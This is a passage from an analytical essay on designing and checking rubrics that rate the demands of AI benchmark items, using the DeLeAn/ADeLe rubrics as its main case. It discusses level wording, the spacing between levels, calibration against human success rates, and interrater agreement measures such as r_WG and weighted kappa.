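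*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), a Korean writing study, suggests what vague wording can do. It analysed scores that three undergraduates had given to 30 argumentative essays, six by students and 24 by language models, using a rubric with 16 criteria. For spelling, an essay got 10 points if errors were less than 1% of the word count, 5 points for 1% to just under 3%, and 0 for 3% or more. For natural Korean phrasing, it got 5 points if the phrasing was "appropriate" and 0 if it was "inappropriate".

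One reader gave all six GPT-4o essays 0 out of 5 for natural phrasing, and another gave all six a 5. All three readers gave every essay by a language model full marks for spelling.

The adjectives may not explain all of this. The criterion for register, or whether the style suits the genre, has the same two labels, yet 70 of the 72 ratings of the models' essays were full marks. Perhaps the models' essays were so plainly formal that raters would have agreed under any wording, while educated Korean speakers do differ about what sounds natural. Vague labels probably reduce agreement most on borderline cases.

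The usual fix is to replace the adjective with something a rater can point to, such as the number of phrases that read like a translation from English. But an essay might contain no such phrases and still sound odd, so the feature has to be a large part of what people mean by the ability, as well as observable.

### Two constructs in one level

Phillips and colleagues recommend one concept per rated item, and they warn about the word "and" in anchors. If an anchor joins two behaviours, a rater who sees only one of them does not know whether the person has earned the rating.

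DeLeAn has this problem in places. Its level 4 description for conceptualisation, learning and abstraction mentions combining concepts, making complex analogies between diverse areas, *and* testing complex hypotheses. But one of the level 4 anchors involves working out which features of text messages go with quick replies, to predict response times for new messages. That takes hypotheses, but no obvious analogy between different areas. The anchor implies that a task can reach level 4 without meeting the whole description, but a rater who reads the description strictly would disagree, so tasks that meet half of it would tend to split raters between levels 3 and 4.

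In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) recommend having a language model judge each criterion in a separate query, so that its opinion on one does not affect the others. ADeLe's ratings also used separate queries. This helps when the constructs are in different rubrics, but not when they are in the same sentence.

"Or" is often safer than "and" in a level description, provided that either condition alone is enough. If a system can meet one condition without the other and people care about the difference, the scale needs splitting.

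### Adjacent levels that overlap

The descriptions of two neighbouring levels can both fit the same item. *ALICE* (Sun, Gombert and colleagues, 2026) found that this is common in rubrics for marking short answers. Its dataset has 16,572 answers in German to 112 science and mathematics questions, with a description of each level for each question. Often the higher level requires X and Y, while the lower one requires X or Y. An answer with both X and Y therefore fits both descriptions.

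To see how widespread this was, they used a natural language inference model to classify each level as implying, contradicting or being neutral towards the level below it. Neighbouring levels usually did not contradict each other, and their meanings often overlapped.

This overlap is mostly harmless if raters know to choose the highest level that fits. Sun and colleagues trained their main scoring models to compare all the levels for a question and choose the best match, because checking each level separately could produce more than one "yes". Higher levels on a demand scale also build on lower ones. Tracking a changing rule also requires spotting patterns, so a level 4 task will normally satisfy much of the level 1 description.

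The overlap in DeLeAn's rubric for critical thinking processes is harder to excuse. One of the anchors at level 0 is recall of facts without further processing, but the description of level 1 also covers recalling facts, including directly from memory. A rater following the level 0 anchor would put "What is the capital of Spain?" at 0, while a rater who takes the highest level that fits would put it at 1. Clearer wording would reserve level 1 for tasks in which the solver has to do something with the fact, as in the level 1 anchor that asks for the date five years and six months before January 1956.

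If the boundaries between levels are blurred, raters should often miss by one level. Rao and Callison-Burch had Google's Gemini-3-Flash rate 100 synthetic chatbot conversations on four graded criteria, such as helpfulness and naturalness. Depending on the criterion, it matched the reference level 38–58% of the time and was within one level 85–93% of the time. These results are consistent with overlapping levels, but the model was also lenient on average, and a lenient judge can miss by one level even when the boundaries are clear.

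### Anchors that vary in topic as well as difficulty

If every high-level anchor is about science and every low-level one is about shopping, raters may rate the topic rather than the ability. Using high-level and low-level anchors on the same subject reduces this risk, but only if their other demands are roughly the same.

In the verbal expression rubric, three of the anchor examples involve increasingly advanced mathematics. The level 3 example is writing notes to guide a reader through a simple geometry proof. The level 4 example is writing lecture notes that connect multivariable calculus with linear algebra. The level 5+ example is writing part of a graduate textbook on Lie groups, which mathematicians use to study continuous symmetry. The writing probably gets harder too, but a rater could easily conclude that advanced mathematics makes a task high in expression, which is close to the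 mistake that the rule about jargon is meant to prevent.

A better series would keep the mathematics fixed and vary the writing task. The writer might state a theorem in one line, then explain its proof to a classmate, then write a chapter that works for both beginners and specialists. Another level 4 anchor, writing software documentation that is useful to both novices and experts, is already similar.

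If the fault is serious, raters will give high expression levels to advanced questions that need only a short, plain answer. Smith and Kendall's second sorting could catch the problem earlier if a new group rated each anchor on several scales, without knowing where it came from, rather than sorting the anchors into 18 piles. An incident at work usually belongs to one dimension, but a task has a level on every dimension. DeLeAn has 324 anchors (18 rubrics, six levels and three anchors each), so the job is manageable. The builders would then look for anchors that miss their intended level, and for series in which some other demand rises along with the intended one.

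### Missing levels and open tops

Many rubrics describe only some of the scores that raters can give. In the Korean study, most criteria had descriptions for two or three scores, such as 5, 3 and 1. Park and Han found that 47 of the 1,440 scores fell between the printed anchors, with no rule for interpreting them.

The averages imply that one reader gave an essay 1 point for creative wording, even though the scale defined only scores of 0 for no instances, 5 for one instance and 10 for two or more.

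To test whether the stray scores mattered, Park and Han moved all 47 down to the next anchor, then repeated the test by moving them up instead. No group's average changed by more than 1.56 points out of 100, and the student essays stayed in last place both times. The stray scores therefore had little effect here, but they made up only about 3% of all scores.

DeLeAn avoids the problem by describing every level. A rater who thinks an item is between 3 and 4 still has to pick one, but both levels have a description.

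Unlike the lower levels, the top level, 5+, has no upper limit. For conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, it includes both the self-referential grid puzzle and designing a new electronic instrument after studying the blueprints of synthesisers, amplifiers and effects pedals. One of these tasks may be much harder than the other, but the scale has no higher level for it.

Phillips and colleagues had the opposite problem. They built a five-point rubric from the experience of people already serving in military units, but the students in the entry-level class all averaged between 1 and 1.5, so it was useless for telling them apart. The spelling criterion in the Korean study had the same fault at the top of the scale, since every essay by a language model got full marks. In both cases the levels may have been clear, but they didn't match the range of ability being rated.

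Rao and Callison-Burch encourage bounded scales with clear behavioural anchors. That is good advice for grading answers, since an answer can be fully correct, but it is harder to follow when rating demands, because someone can always write a harder task. A reasonable compromise is to leave the top level open at 5+, track how many items are rated there, and add a level 6 once raters can describe what separates the harder ones. Only the items at 5+ would then need new ratings, as long as the lower levels stayed the same.

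### A worked example

DeLeAn has no separate scale for planning, so suppose someone wants to write one. The general description might be: "How far the task requires working out the order of several actions before starting. Neither a longer list of actions nor a need for specialist knowledge raises the level by itself." A first draft of levels 1 to 3, with one anchor each, could look like this:

| Level | Description | Anchor |
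|---|---|---|
| 1 | One action has to come before another, and it is obvious which | A student must pass Algebra before taking Statistics. Which course comes first? |
| 2 | Several actions depend on others, but choosing any action that is currently possible never causes trouble later | Put six courses in an order that respects a list of prerequisites |
| 3 | An action that is currently possible can put the goal out of reach, so the solver has to look ahead | Draw up a treatment schedule for a patient with both tuberculosis and HIV |

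The descriptions use features a rater can check. At level 2, for example, the student can take any course whose prerequisites are complete and will never get stuck.

The level 3 anchor is faulty. It requires a lot of medical knowledge, so a system could fail it without being bad at planning. A specialist, meanwhile, might know the recommended schedule by heart and need hardly any planning, which is a worse problem. If ten colleagues saw the anchor without its label and were asked what it mainly tests, most would probably say medical knowledge.

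One possible fix is to return to the course example and state every relevant fact in the question: "A student takes one course per term and has four terms to complete Algebra, Statistics, History and Drawing. Statistics requires Algebra and runs only in the second term. Plan the four terms." History is available in the first term, but a student who starts with it can't take Algebra in time for Statistics. The solver has to notice this before choosing, as the level 3 description requires.

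The other two anchors at each level should be about something else, or raters may think the scale is about timetables. At level 3, one could be a set of errands in which the nearest shop closes last. The repaired anchor also makes the boundary rule easy to test. Adding eight more courses with no prerequisites, and eight more terms to take them in, would lengthen the question but keep it at level 3.

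## Setting the distance between levels

The planning levels above are in a sensible order, but the steps between them may not be equal. Going from level 1 to level 2 means keeping track of more courses, while going from level 2 to level 3 means looking ahead. We can't tell from the rubric whether the second step is the same size as the first or five times as large.

For many purposes, the spacing between levels doesn't matter. To find out whether a system can do level 3 planning, we only need to know which tasks are at level 3. Spacing matters when people talk about amounts. Suppose a company's models go from level 1 to level 2 in one year and from level 2 to level 4 in the next. Progress has accelerated only if the two upper steps together are larger than the first step. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the same point about AI progress generally.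 Rates of change are only meaningful if the intervals are consistent, and phrases like "10x better" also need a true zero.

Comparing two abilities requires even more, because something must link their scales. Without that link, a 4 for logical reasoning and a 3 for verbal comprehension don't show that a system reasons better than it reads. Zhou and colleagues rely on such comparisons when they estimate one ability, because they leave out any item with a higher level on another dimension.

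Levels could be spaced by counting something, such as the number of components in a reasoning problem. Zhou and colleagues considered generating items this way but decided that the resulting scales would be too narrow and impossible to compare with each other. They instead spaced the levels by the share of people who would succeed, which at least makes sense for any kind of task.

### The one-in-ten rule

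The spacing between levels came from the knowledge rubrics, where levels 1 to 5 roughly correspond to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. Zhou and colleagues considered statistics on how many people reach each stage and how specialised each stage is. They concluded that roughly one person in 10^(l−1) can solve a question at level l, so everyone can solve one at level 1, one person in ten at level 2, and one in 100 at level 3. They adopted this as a rule of thumb for all the scales.

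Specialisation explains much of why so few people can answer the chemistry question. Far more than one adult in 1,000 has a degree, but only a few of those degrees are in chemistry, and some chemistry graduates will have forgotten the answer. Abilities like attention, which nobody takes a degree in, may not become rarer at the same rate from one level to the next.

The preprint also gives a more formal version. Imagine drawing many random samples of 10^l people. An item's level is the lowest l for which at least 95% of the samples contain someone who solves it. (The preprint says "highest", but that can't be right. If 95% of samples of ten people contain a success, then even more samples of 100 people will, and so on, so there is no highest number.)

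We can turn this into success rates. If a proportion p of people can solve an item, the chance that everyone in a sample of n people fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The definition therefore requires

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.95, or p ≥ 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For level 1, n is 10 and 0.05^(1/10) is about 0.74, so at least 26% of people must be able to solve the item. Items that at least 95% of people can solve are at level 0, so the band for level 1 runs from 26% to 95%. The other bands are calculated the same way.

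| Level | People per sample | Share who succeed, formal version | Share who succeed, rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 95% or more | – |
| 1 | 10 | 26% to 95% | 100% |
| 2 | 100 | 3% to 26% | 10% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.3% to 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.03% to 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 5+ | 100,000 or more | Below 0.03% | 0.01% or less |

The two versions agree well from level 2 upwards but disagree below that. An item that everyone can solve is at level 1 by the rule of thumb and at level 0 by the formal version. The formal version also has a shorter first step, since the boundary falls by less than a factor of four between levels 0 and 1 and by about a factor of ten at each later step. In the same passage, Zhou and colleagues suggest that a ten-option question, which one person in ten would guess correctly, is at level 1 for unguessability, but both versions in the table would put it at level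 2.

A more serious problem is that some anchor examples don't follow the rule. In the rubric for attention and scan, one level 2 anchor is finding who wears glasses in a formal photo of ten students, and the barbecue photo with 15 people is at level 3. Nearly any adult with normal eyesight can do both tasks, but under the rule only one person in ten could do the first and one in 100 could do the second.

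The levels also depend on which people are counted, and Zhou and colleagues refer only to "individuals". Children under five make up more than 5% of the world's population, so if everyone counts, hardly any written question could be at level 0.

### Is level 6 twice level 3?

Zhou and colleagues aim for more than equal steps between levels. They designed the scales as ratio scales, so an item at level 6 is meant to demand twice as much as an item at level 3.

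Zhou and colleagues argue that an absolute zero makes sense for AI because a developer can give a machine as little computing power or time as they like, whereas psychologists can manage with interval scales because no human has zero ability. The rubrics do have a natural zero, since some tasks require no verbal expression. Zhou and colleagues concede that the rubrics show only ordered levels, but note that researchers commonly treat scales with five or more levels as interval or ratio scales. That convention may be good enough for many calculations, but it doesn't make the steps between levels equal.

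They also explain what "twice" would mean. Researchers can fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to a system's success rate at each level. According to Zhou and colleagues, doubling the level of an item halves the log odds of success, and halving the level doubles them. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The log odds are the logarithm of that number, so they are 0 when the chance is 50%.)

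This is not how a logistic curve works. Its equation is

log odds = k(a − d),

where a is the system's ability, d is the item's demand level and k is the steepness of the curve. Each extra level subtracts the same amount, k. The table uses the ability of 4.3 from the Llama example, with k set to 1 for simplicity.

| Demand level | Log odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 96% |
| 2 | 2.3 | 91% |
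| 3 | 1.3 | 79% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 57% |
| 5 | −0.7 | 33% |
| 6 | −1.7 | 15% |

Going from level 2 to level 4 lowers the log odds from 2.3 to 0.3, which is much less than half of 2.3. Going from level 3 to level 6 makes them negative. Doubling the level halves the log odds only if the starting level is a third of the system's ability, so about 1.4 in this example.

The claim also conflicts with the definition of ability as the level at which a system's success rate is 50%. If doubling the level always halved the log odds of success, positive log odds would shrink but never reach zero. A system with a better than 50% chance on easy items would therefore stay above 50% however hard the items became, so it would have no ability level.

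"Twice the level" has no fixed meaning in terms of rarity either. Under the rule of thumb, one person in 100 can solve a level 3 item and one in 100,000 can solve a level 6 item, so success is a thousand times rarer at level 6. But it is only a hundred times rarer at level 4 than at level 2, and ten times rarer at level 2 than at level 1. Earthquake magnitudes have the same property, so people don't usually describe a magnitude 6 earthquake as twice a magnitude 3.

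Interpreting "twice level 3" as "as rare as solving two unrelated level 3 items" doesn't make it level 6 under the rule of thumb. The share of people who can do two unrelated tasks is the product of the two shares, so their logarithms add. One in 100 times one in 100 is one in 10,000, which is level 5. (It would be level 6 if the rule were one in 10^l.) Zhou and colleagues would also have reason to reject this interpretation, because they regard bundling tasks as a way to make an item harder without increasing its demand on the ability.

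So the claim to a ratio scale fails, at least as stated. An interval scale is easier to defend. On a logistic curve, equal steps change the log odds by equal amounts, so if a system's results fit such a curve closely, there is some evidence that the levels are evenly spaced for that system.

### Michell's objection

Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, would require more evidence before accepting even an interval scale. *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (Michell, 1997) divides measurement into two tasks: showing that an attribute is a quantity, and finding a way to estimate how much of it there is. Michell thinks psychologists have skipped the first task.

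Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, partly blames Stevens, who defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules. By that definition, anyone who follows a rubric is measuring something, whether or not the attribute comes in amounts.

*Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders* (Michell, 2012) contains the argument most directly relevant to rubrics. A heterogeneous order is one whose steps differ in kind. Michell's example, from Kant, is the series human, primate, mammal, vertebrate, animal. Each concept is more general than the last, so the order is real. But humans differ from other primates in a different way than primates differ from other mammals, so it makes no sense to ask which gap is bigger. Michell thinks mental abilities are like this, because a harder test item requires different knowledge and strategies from an easier one.

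DeLeAn's rubric for conceptualisation, learning and abstraction fits this description well, since the kind of difficulty changes from one level to the next.

But Michell acknowledges that things can differ in kind while the attribute behind them is a quantity. Ice, water and steam are very different, yet temperature rises smoothly through all three. People could also rank things by heat long before they had thermometers, so an attribute we can only rank today might turn out to be measurable. And some tasks get harder without any obvious change in kind. Remembering eight digits seems to take more of the same ability as remembering seven. The objection therefore seems strong for abstraction and weaker for attention, where some of the anchors differ mainly in how much there is to search.

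Michell doubts that good results could settle the matter. Test designers usually discard items that fit their model badly, and with enough effort they can assemble a test that fits almost any model. This criticism applies less to Zhou and colleagues, because they did not choose ADeLe's items to fit a curve. But a heterogeneous order could also produce a smooth curve, since people and systems make occasional mistakes at every level.

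Counting how many people succeed doesn't answer Michell either. We could rank prisons by how rarely anyone escapes, and "ten times fewer escapes" would be a valid quantity. But it would only describe escapes. One prison might be more secure than the next because it has a higher wall, and another because its guards are better paid.

Michell suggests that psychologists could say openly that they are assuming the attribute is a quantity and that this assumption needs to be checked. Binet, who built the first intelligence scale, denied that it measured intelligence. Michell agrees with him that most practical decisions only require putting people in the right order. The same is true of many decisions about AI systems, such as which of two models to use for legal work.

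### Checking the spacing against people

Researchers don't have to settle what abilities are to check whether one person in ten solves a level 2 item. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues tried to check this for the world population in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026). Several of them also worked on ADeLe.

The questions were text-only, had known human success rates, and came from five sources: the school tests PISA and TIMSS, a public set of reasoning tests called ICAR, the UK Biobank health study, and ReliabilityBench, a benchmark that 189 people in Britain and the US had also taken. A language model rated the questions with the DeLeAn rubrics.

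None of these samples resembles the world's population, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate success rates for that population. In one example, pupils had to work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19% of the PISA sample succeeded. The researchers gave a model the question, the success rate and a description of the pupils. They asked it for the chance that a randomly chosen person in the world would get the question right, taking account of factors such as age, schooling and forgetting.

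They then estimated the factor by which success falls from one level to the next on each scale, which they call the base. The one-in-ten rule assumes a base of 10 on every scale. The last column of the table shows the base raised to the fourth power, because there are four steps from level 1 to level 5.

| Scale | Estimated base | Fall in success from level 1 to level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One-in-ten rule | 10 | 10,000-fold |
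| Volume | 32 | 1,000,000-fold |
| Attention and scan | 17 | 87,000-fold |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 2,000-fold |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 670-fold |
| Conceptualisation | 3.2 | 100-fold |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | 9-fold |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | 7-fold |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 2.5-fold |

If these numbers are roughly right, a level means different things on different scales. Four levels of spatial reasoning would make less difference to human success than one level of attention. Romero and colleagues describe bases between about 3 and 10 as well calibrated, which is generous, because a base of 3.2 means a hundredfold fall over four levels and the rule requires a ten-thousandfold one.

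There is good reason to doubt the exact numbers, though, because each line runs through the average difficulty at no more than five levels, and the human tests contain few questions at the higher ones. Mind modelling had a negative slope, as if questions at higher levels were easier, and Romero and colleagues suggest this is because it had so few examples at levels 3 and 4. School tests also tend to consist of questions that a fair number of pupils can answer. Leaving out questions that only one person in 10,000 could answer tends to make a scale look flatter than it is, which could explain some of the low bases.

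The larger doubt is about the language models' estimates. To check them, Romero and colleagues used cases with known answers. They gave a model the success rate of one group, such as the older participants or the pupils of one country, and asked it to estimate the success rate of everyone who took the test. This worked well on ICAR, where the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 from assuming that everyone would do as well as the group.

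On TIMSS, the five language models' average errors were 12 to 16 points, and their correlations with the true rates ranged from 0.53 to 0.71. Using each country's own success rate without adjustment gave an average error of 13 points and a correlation of 0.83, so the models' adjustments mostly made the estimates worse.

The errors also varied between groups of countries. The correlation was about 0.59 for a group that included the US, England and Australia, and about 0.02 for one that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the method is sensitive to cultural distance rather than randomly unreliable. They may be right, but most people live outside the countries where it works.

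Nobody can check the final step, from the test-takers to the whole world, because nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity. The models' estimates also differed. For the PISA questions, DeepSeek-V3.1's estimates for the world differed from the pupils' actual results by 13 points on average, and GPT-4.1's by 33, so the two models' estimates were at least 20 points apart on average. That is a large gap when the boundary between levels 1 and 2 is at 26%.

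Other researchers who reused the data judged the extrapolation to the world's population too fragile and left it out. They used 183 TIMSS questions for 13- and 14-year-olds, and the international average success rate on each, to define two hypothetical pupils. The first gets a question right if at least half of real pupils did, and the second if at least 20% did, so the second is roughly a pupil in the top fifth. They then estimated these pupils' abilities much as they estimated an AI system's. Wherever they could make the comparison, language models overtook the stronger pupil in 2023 or 2024.

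The baseline is approximate, because no real pupil answers questions so tidily. But finding out whether a model is above or below a pupil only requires the levels to be in the right order, so we can't use the baseline to check whether they are evenly spaced.

### How PISA does it

PISA avoids part of the problem by basing difficulty on pupils' answers rather than experts' opinions. The walking question counts as difficult because only 19% of pupils got it right. Once every question has a place on the scale, the scale can be divided into levels, each with a description based on the questions that fall within it.

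In the simplest model of this type, a pupil's log odds of success depend only on the pupil's ability minus the question's difficulty. Equal distances on the scale then mean equal changes in log odds for every pupil, and the statisticians can check this prediction against the data. In DeLeAn, by contrast, equal spacing is a design goal. Michell's objection applies to both, because the PISA model also assumes that ability is a quantity.

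The PISA method is expensive because it needs a large sample of people to answer each question, and it can't measure difficulty at the top of a scale like DeLeAn's. PISA tests more than 400,000 pupils. If all of them tried a question that one person in 100,000 can solve, about four would get it right.

### When people and machines find different things hard

All of this calibrates the scales to people, and the spacing between levels may not carry over to machines. Zhou and colleagues note in the preprint that AI systems may solve very hard college-level mathematics problems and still struggle with some basic arithmetic.

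Romero and colleagues reply that human and machine errors are correlated if difficulty is measured well. They cite earlier work in which language models' success on simple tasks, such as addition and anagrams, fell along a logistic curve as the tasks got harder. They also cite METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which found that models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer.

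This is decent evidence that the order of the levels often carries over, but a correlation can be high even when the distances between levels differ. If a system succeeds on 80% of level 2 items, 78% of level 3 items and 75% of level 4 items, the order is right, but the steps are so small that its estimated ability depends mostly on extending the curve beyond the data. If a system does better at level 4 than at level 2, the order is wrong for that system, and a single ability score would be misleading.

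The distances between levels are most likely to differ between people and language models on the knowledge scales. Few people can answer graduate-level questions, largely because people specialise. If one person in 10,000 can answer a level 5 question in law, and the same share can answer one in chemistry, then about one in 100 million can answer both, assuming the two abilities are unrelated. A language model trained on textbooks in both subjects doesn't have to specialise, so the step from level 4 to level 5 may be much smaller for it than for a person.

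## Measuring agreement between human raters

The distance between levels hardly matters if one rater gives an item a 2 and another gives it a 4. Before anyone uses a rubric on thousands of items, its builders need to check that different raters assign the same levels to the same items. The results can be hard to interpret, because two widely accepted statistics can indicate good and poor agreement for the same set of ratings.

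### Running a rating study

Ideally, the raters are people who didn't write the rubric and have only its text to go on. The writers remember what they meant, so they can agree with each other even where the text is vague. Raters also need to know enough about the subject to see what an item demands. Someone who has never studied law can't easily tell whether a question about serving legal papers is routine or obscure.

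Each item needs at least two raters, and three are better. If one rater gives an item a 2 and another gives it a 4, we can't tell which rating is unusual. A third rating of 4 suggests that the 2 was a slip, although two people can make the same mistake.

The sample should include items from every level. Test questions tend to bunch at a few levels, so a purely random sample might contain almost no items from the others. Nobody knows the levels before the study, but a provisional rating by one person or a language model is good enough for picking the sample.

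Raters benefit from practising together on a few extra items first, as Phillips and colleagues found with their military scales. They should then rate alone, because once people have discussed an item, their agreement partly depends on who was persuasive. Researchers should calculate agreement from the independent ratings and use discussion only to settle the final levels.

*Calibration of AI large language models with human subject matter experts* followed this order in a study of dental education. After a calibration workshop, three trained experts each marked 2,358 short answers on a scale from 0 to 12 without seeing each other's marks. If their marks differed by more than one point, they met to agree on a mark. Otherwise the answer got the average of their marks. These experts were grading answers, but the same design works for rating demands.

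### How ADeLe's raters worked

Zhou and colleagues drew 50 items at random for each of the 18 rubrics, or 900 in all, with at least three at each level. They presumably used GPT-4o's ratings to determine the items' levels, since no human had rated them yet.

Five of the paper's authors served as raters, and three of them rated each item independently. The raters then met to discuss any item whose highest and lowest ratings were two or more levels apart, until they agreed on a level. Every other item received the majority rating, which always existed because three ratings within one level of each other can include at most two different levels. For example, an item with ratings of 3, 3 and 4 became a 3 without discussion, while ratings of 2, 3, 4 or 2, 2, 4 required discussion.

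The paper calls the result a Delphi consensus, after a method for pooling expert opinion. In a classic Delphi study, the experts stay anonymous and revise their answers over several rounds, each time after seeing a summary of the group's responses. This makes it harder for one confident or senior person to sway the rest. A meeting gives less protection against that, but is probably better for discovering that somebody has misread a word.

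Rating 50 items on one rubric usually took 30 to 60 minutes. At that speed, the five authors spent 27 to 54 hours in total on their 2,700 ratings. One person would need roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours to rate all of ADeLe on all 18 rubrics, so a language model rated the items instead.

Agreement before the meeting averaged 0.83 on an index called r_WG, which has a maximum of 1. It varied considerably between dimensions:

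| Human r_WG | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| 0.90–0.91 | Attention and scan, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, natural sciences |
| 0.84–0.88 | Critical thinking processes, spatio-physical reasoning, everyday knowledge, formal sciences, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, volume |
| 0.77–0.80 | Calibrating knowns and unknowns, atypicality, identifying relevant information, conceptualisation, mind modelling |
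| 0.70–0.73 | Applied sciences (0.73), social sciences and humanities (0.70) |

With only 50 items per dimension, a gap of 0.02 or 0.03 between two dimensions is probably noise, but the gap between 0.70 and 0.91 is too large to be noise.

During the meetings, the raters found several reasons for their disagreements. Some had misread words or technical terms, mainly those whose main everyday language isn't English. Some lacked the knowledge to judge the most specialised items. Cultural differences affected some ratings, particularly on the knowledge scales. In a few cases, raters couldn't explain their ratings afterwards, and Zhou and colleagues suggest they may have been tired.

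These causes need different remedies, so rewriting the rubric won't resolve every disagreement. Clearer wording will help if raters misread a word in the rubric. If they don't know enough medicine to rate a medical question, the rubric may be fine, and a doctor should rate the question instead. Tired raters need shorter sessions.

### What r_WG measures

In *Estimating Within-Group Interrater Reliability With and Without Response Bias* (1983), James, Demaree and Wolf set out r_WG for cases where a group of judges rates a single thing. One of their examples is deciding whether judges agree about a possible anchor for a job-rating scale. The index compares the judges' disagreement with the disagreement we would expect if they chose levels at random:

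r_WG = 1 − s²/σ²

Here s² is the variance of the ratings for one item: the sum of the squared differences between each rating and the average rating, divided by the number of raters minus one. The other term, σ², is the variance when every level is equally likely. For a scale with A levels, it is (A² − 1)/12, so a six-level scale gives 35/12, or about 2.92.

Suppose three raters give an item 3, 3 and 4. Their average is 3.33 and s² is 0.33, so r_WG is 1 − 0.33/2.92 = 0.89. If they give it 2, 3 and 4, s² is 1 and r_WG is 0.66.

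| Ratings | s² | r_WG |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 3, 4 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 2, 2, 4 | 1.33 | 0.54 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 4.00 | −0.37, usually reset to 0 |

A negative value means that the raters disagreed more than they would have, on average, if they had chosen at random. O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, objects to resetting these values to 0, because they can indicate that the raters have split into two camps.

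The table also gives some idea of what ADeLe's results mean. An average of 0.83 is what we would get if three quarters of the items had ratings like 3, 3, 4 and the rest had ratings like 2, 3, 4. An average of 0.70 is only slightly better than ratings like 2, 3, 4 on every item. (The real ratings were surely more mixed, with some perfect agreement and some bigger gaps.)

### Why 0.7 is a low bar

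Zhou and colleagues note that an r_WG above 0.7 is generally considered good, and every dimension reached at least 0.70. But the threshold has a weak basis. O'Neill traces it to a personal communication in February 1987, which was only a phone call. People also justified it by analogy with reliability, for which 0.7 is a common minimum, but reliability is a different property from agreement.

Raters can also pass the threshold without reading the items. Three raters who noticed that most items are somewhere in the middle could pick 2, 3 or 4 at random each time. The variance of such ratings averages 0.67, so their r_WG would average 1 − 0.67/2.92 = 0.77, which is higher than the values reported for applied sciences and for social sciences and humanities.

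The trouble is assuming that clueless raters would use all six levels equally. James and colleagues knew about this problem, and much of their paper is about "response bias", a shared tendency to prefer certain answers. They proposed replacing σ² with the variance expected from raters who have that bias but no real agreement.

Meyer, Mumford and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Null Distributions When Calculating rwg*, found that organisational researchers mostly use the default null distribution, and they argue that it inflates agreement wherever raters share a bias. They also point out a conflict of interest, because the person who picks the distribution usually wants to report high agreement. Possible sources of bias they list include familiarity with what is being rated and personal relationships between raters, who may agree with each other to stay on good terms.

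ADeLe's raters were co-authors, and its agreement scores use the default assumption that a clueless rater would choose each level equally often. If we assume instead that such a rater would be three times as likely to choose level 2 or 3 as level 0 or 5, with levels 1 and 4 in between, σ² falls from 2.92 to 1.92. The average r_WG then falls from 0.83 to about 0.74, and the lowest from 0.70 to about 0.54. There is no evidence that the raters had this bias, but the size of the drop is a reason not to take 0.83 too literally.

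High agreement is also easier to reach near the ends of a scale, since a rater can't go below 0. O'Neill cites research in which the multi-item version of the index correlated at 0.63 with the average rating. In ADeLe, 26 of the 50 natural science items ended up at level 0. Raters can easily see that a question about contract law requires no chemistry, so some of the 0.91 for that dimension probably comes from easy cases.

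O'Neill describes one alternative, the average deviation, that doesn't require choosing a comparison. It is the average distance between each rating and the mean rating, so it is 0.44 levels for ratings of 3, 3, 4 and 0.67 levels for 2, 3, 4. A result such as "the raters were typically half a level from their average" is easy to understand, but the measure doesn't take chance into account.

### Agreeing without telling items apart

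So far, everything has been about agreement. A demand scale also needs reliability, and r_WG doesn't measure that.

Suppose two raters each rate 50 items. Both give 40 of the items a 3. On the other 10, one rater gives a 3 and the other a 2, with each rater giving the lower score five times. The 40 items each have an r_WG of 1. The ratings on each of the other 10 have a variance of 0.5, so r_WG is 1 − 0.5/2.92 = 0.83. The average over all 50 items is 0.97, which looks excellent.

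But each rater gave five items a 2, and no item got a 2 from both. If rater A gives an item a 2, we learn nothing useful about whether rater B thinks that item is easier than the rest.

Quadratic-weighted kappa exposes the problem. It compares two raters' actual disagreement with the disagreement we would get by shuffling their ratings among the items:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference on the same item) / (average squared difference after shuffling)

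Because the differences are squared, a gap of two levels counts four times as much as a gap of one. In the example, the raters differ by one level on 10 of 50 items, so the average squared difference is 0.20. Each rater gives a 3 to 90% of the items and a 2 to the other 10%. If their ratings were shuffled, they would differ by one level on 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the items. Kappa is 1 − 0.20/0.18 = −0.11, so the raters agreed slightly less than shuffled ratings would.

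In a second example, the raters disagree just as much, but the items are different, with ten at each level from 1 to 5. At each level, the raters agree on eight items, and each rater rates a different one of the other two a level too low. They still differ by one level on 10 of the 50 items, so r_WG is still 0.97. But shuffled ratings would now have an average squared difference of 4.18, so kappa is 1 − 0.20/4.18 = 0.95.

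These raters might be the same two people, with the same habits and rubric. A low kappa can therefore result from unreliable raters or from items that are too alike, and either problem can exist even when r_WG is high. This is the main reason to sample items from every level.

James and colleagues give an example that happens to have the same two values. Ten judges rate one target on six similar questions, nearly always choosing 4 or 5 out of 5. The multi-item version of r_WG is 0.97, and the average correlation between judges is −0.11. They rightly conclude that correlations and similar measures are wrong for that design, because with one target there are no differences between targets to detect. ADeLe's study had 50 items per dimension, and the scale is meant to tell them apart, so the argument for using r_WG alone doesn't apply there.

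### Which index to use

Weighted kappa suits two raters who both rate every item on an ordered scale. Rao and Callison-Burch, for example, use quadratic weights for graded criteria and ordinary kappa for yes-or-no ones, where all disagreements are the same size. With three or more raters, researchers have to average kappa over pairs of raters or use another statistic.

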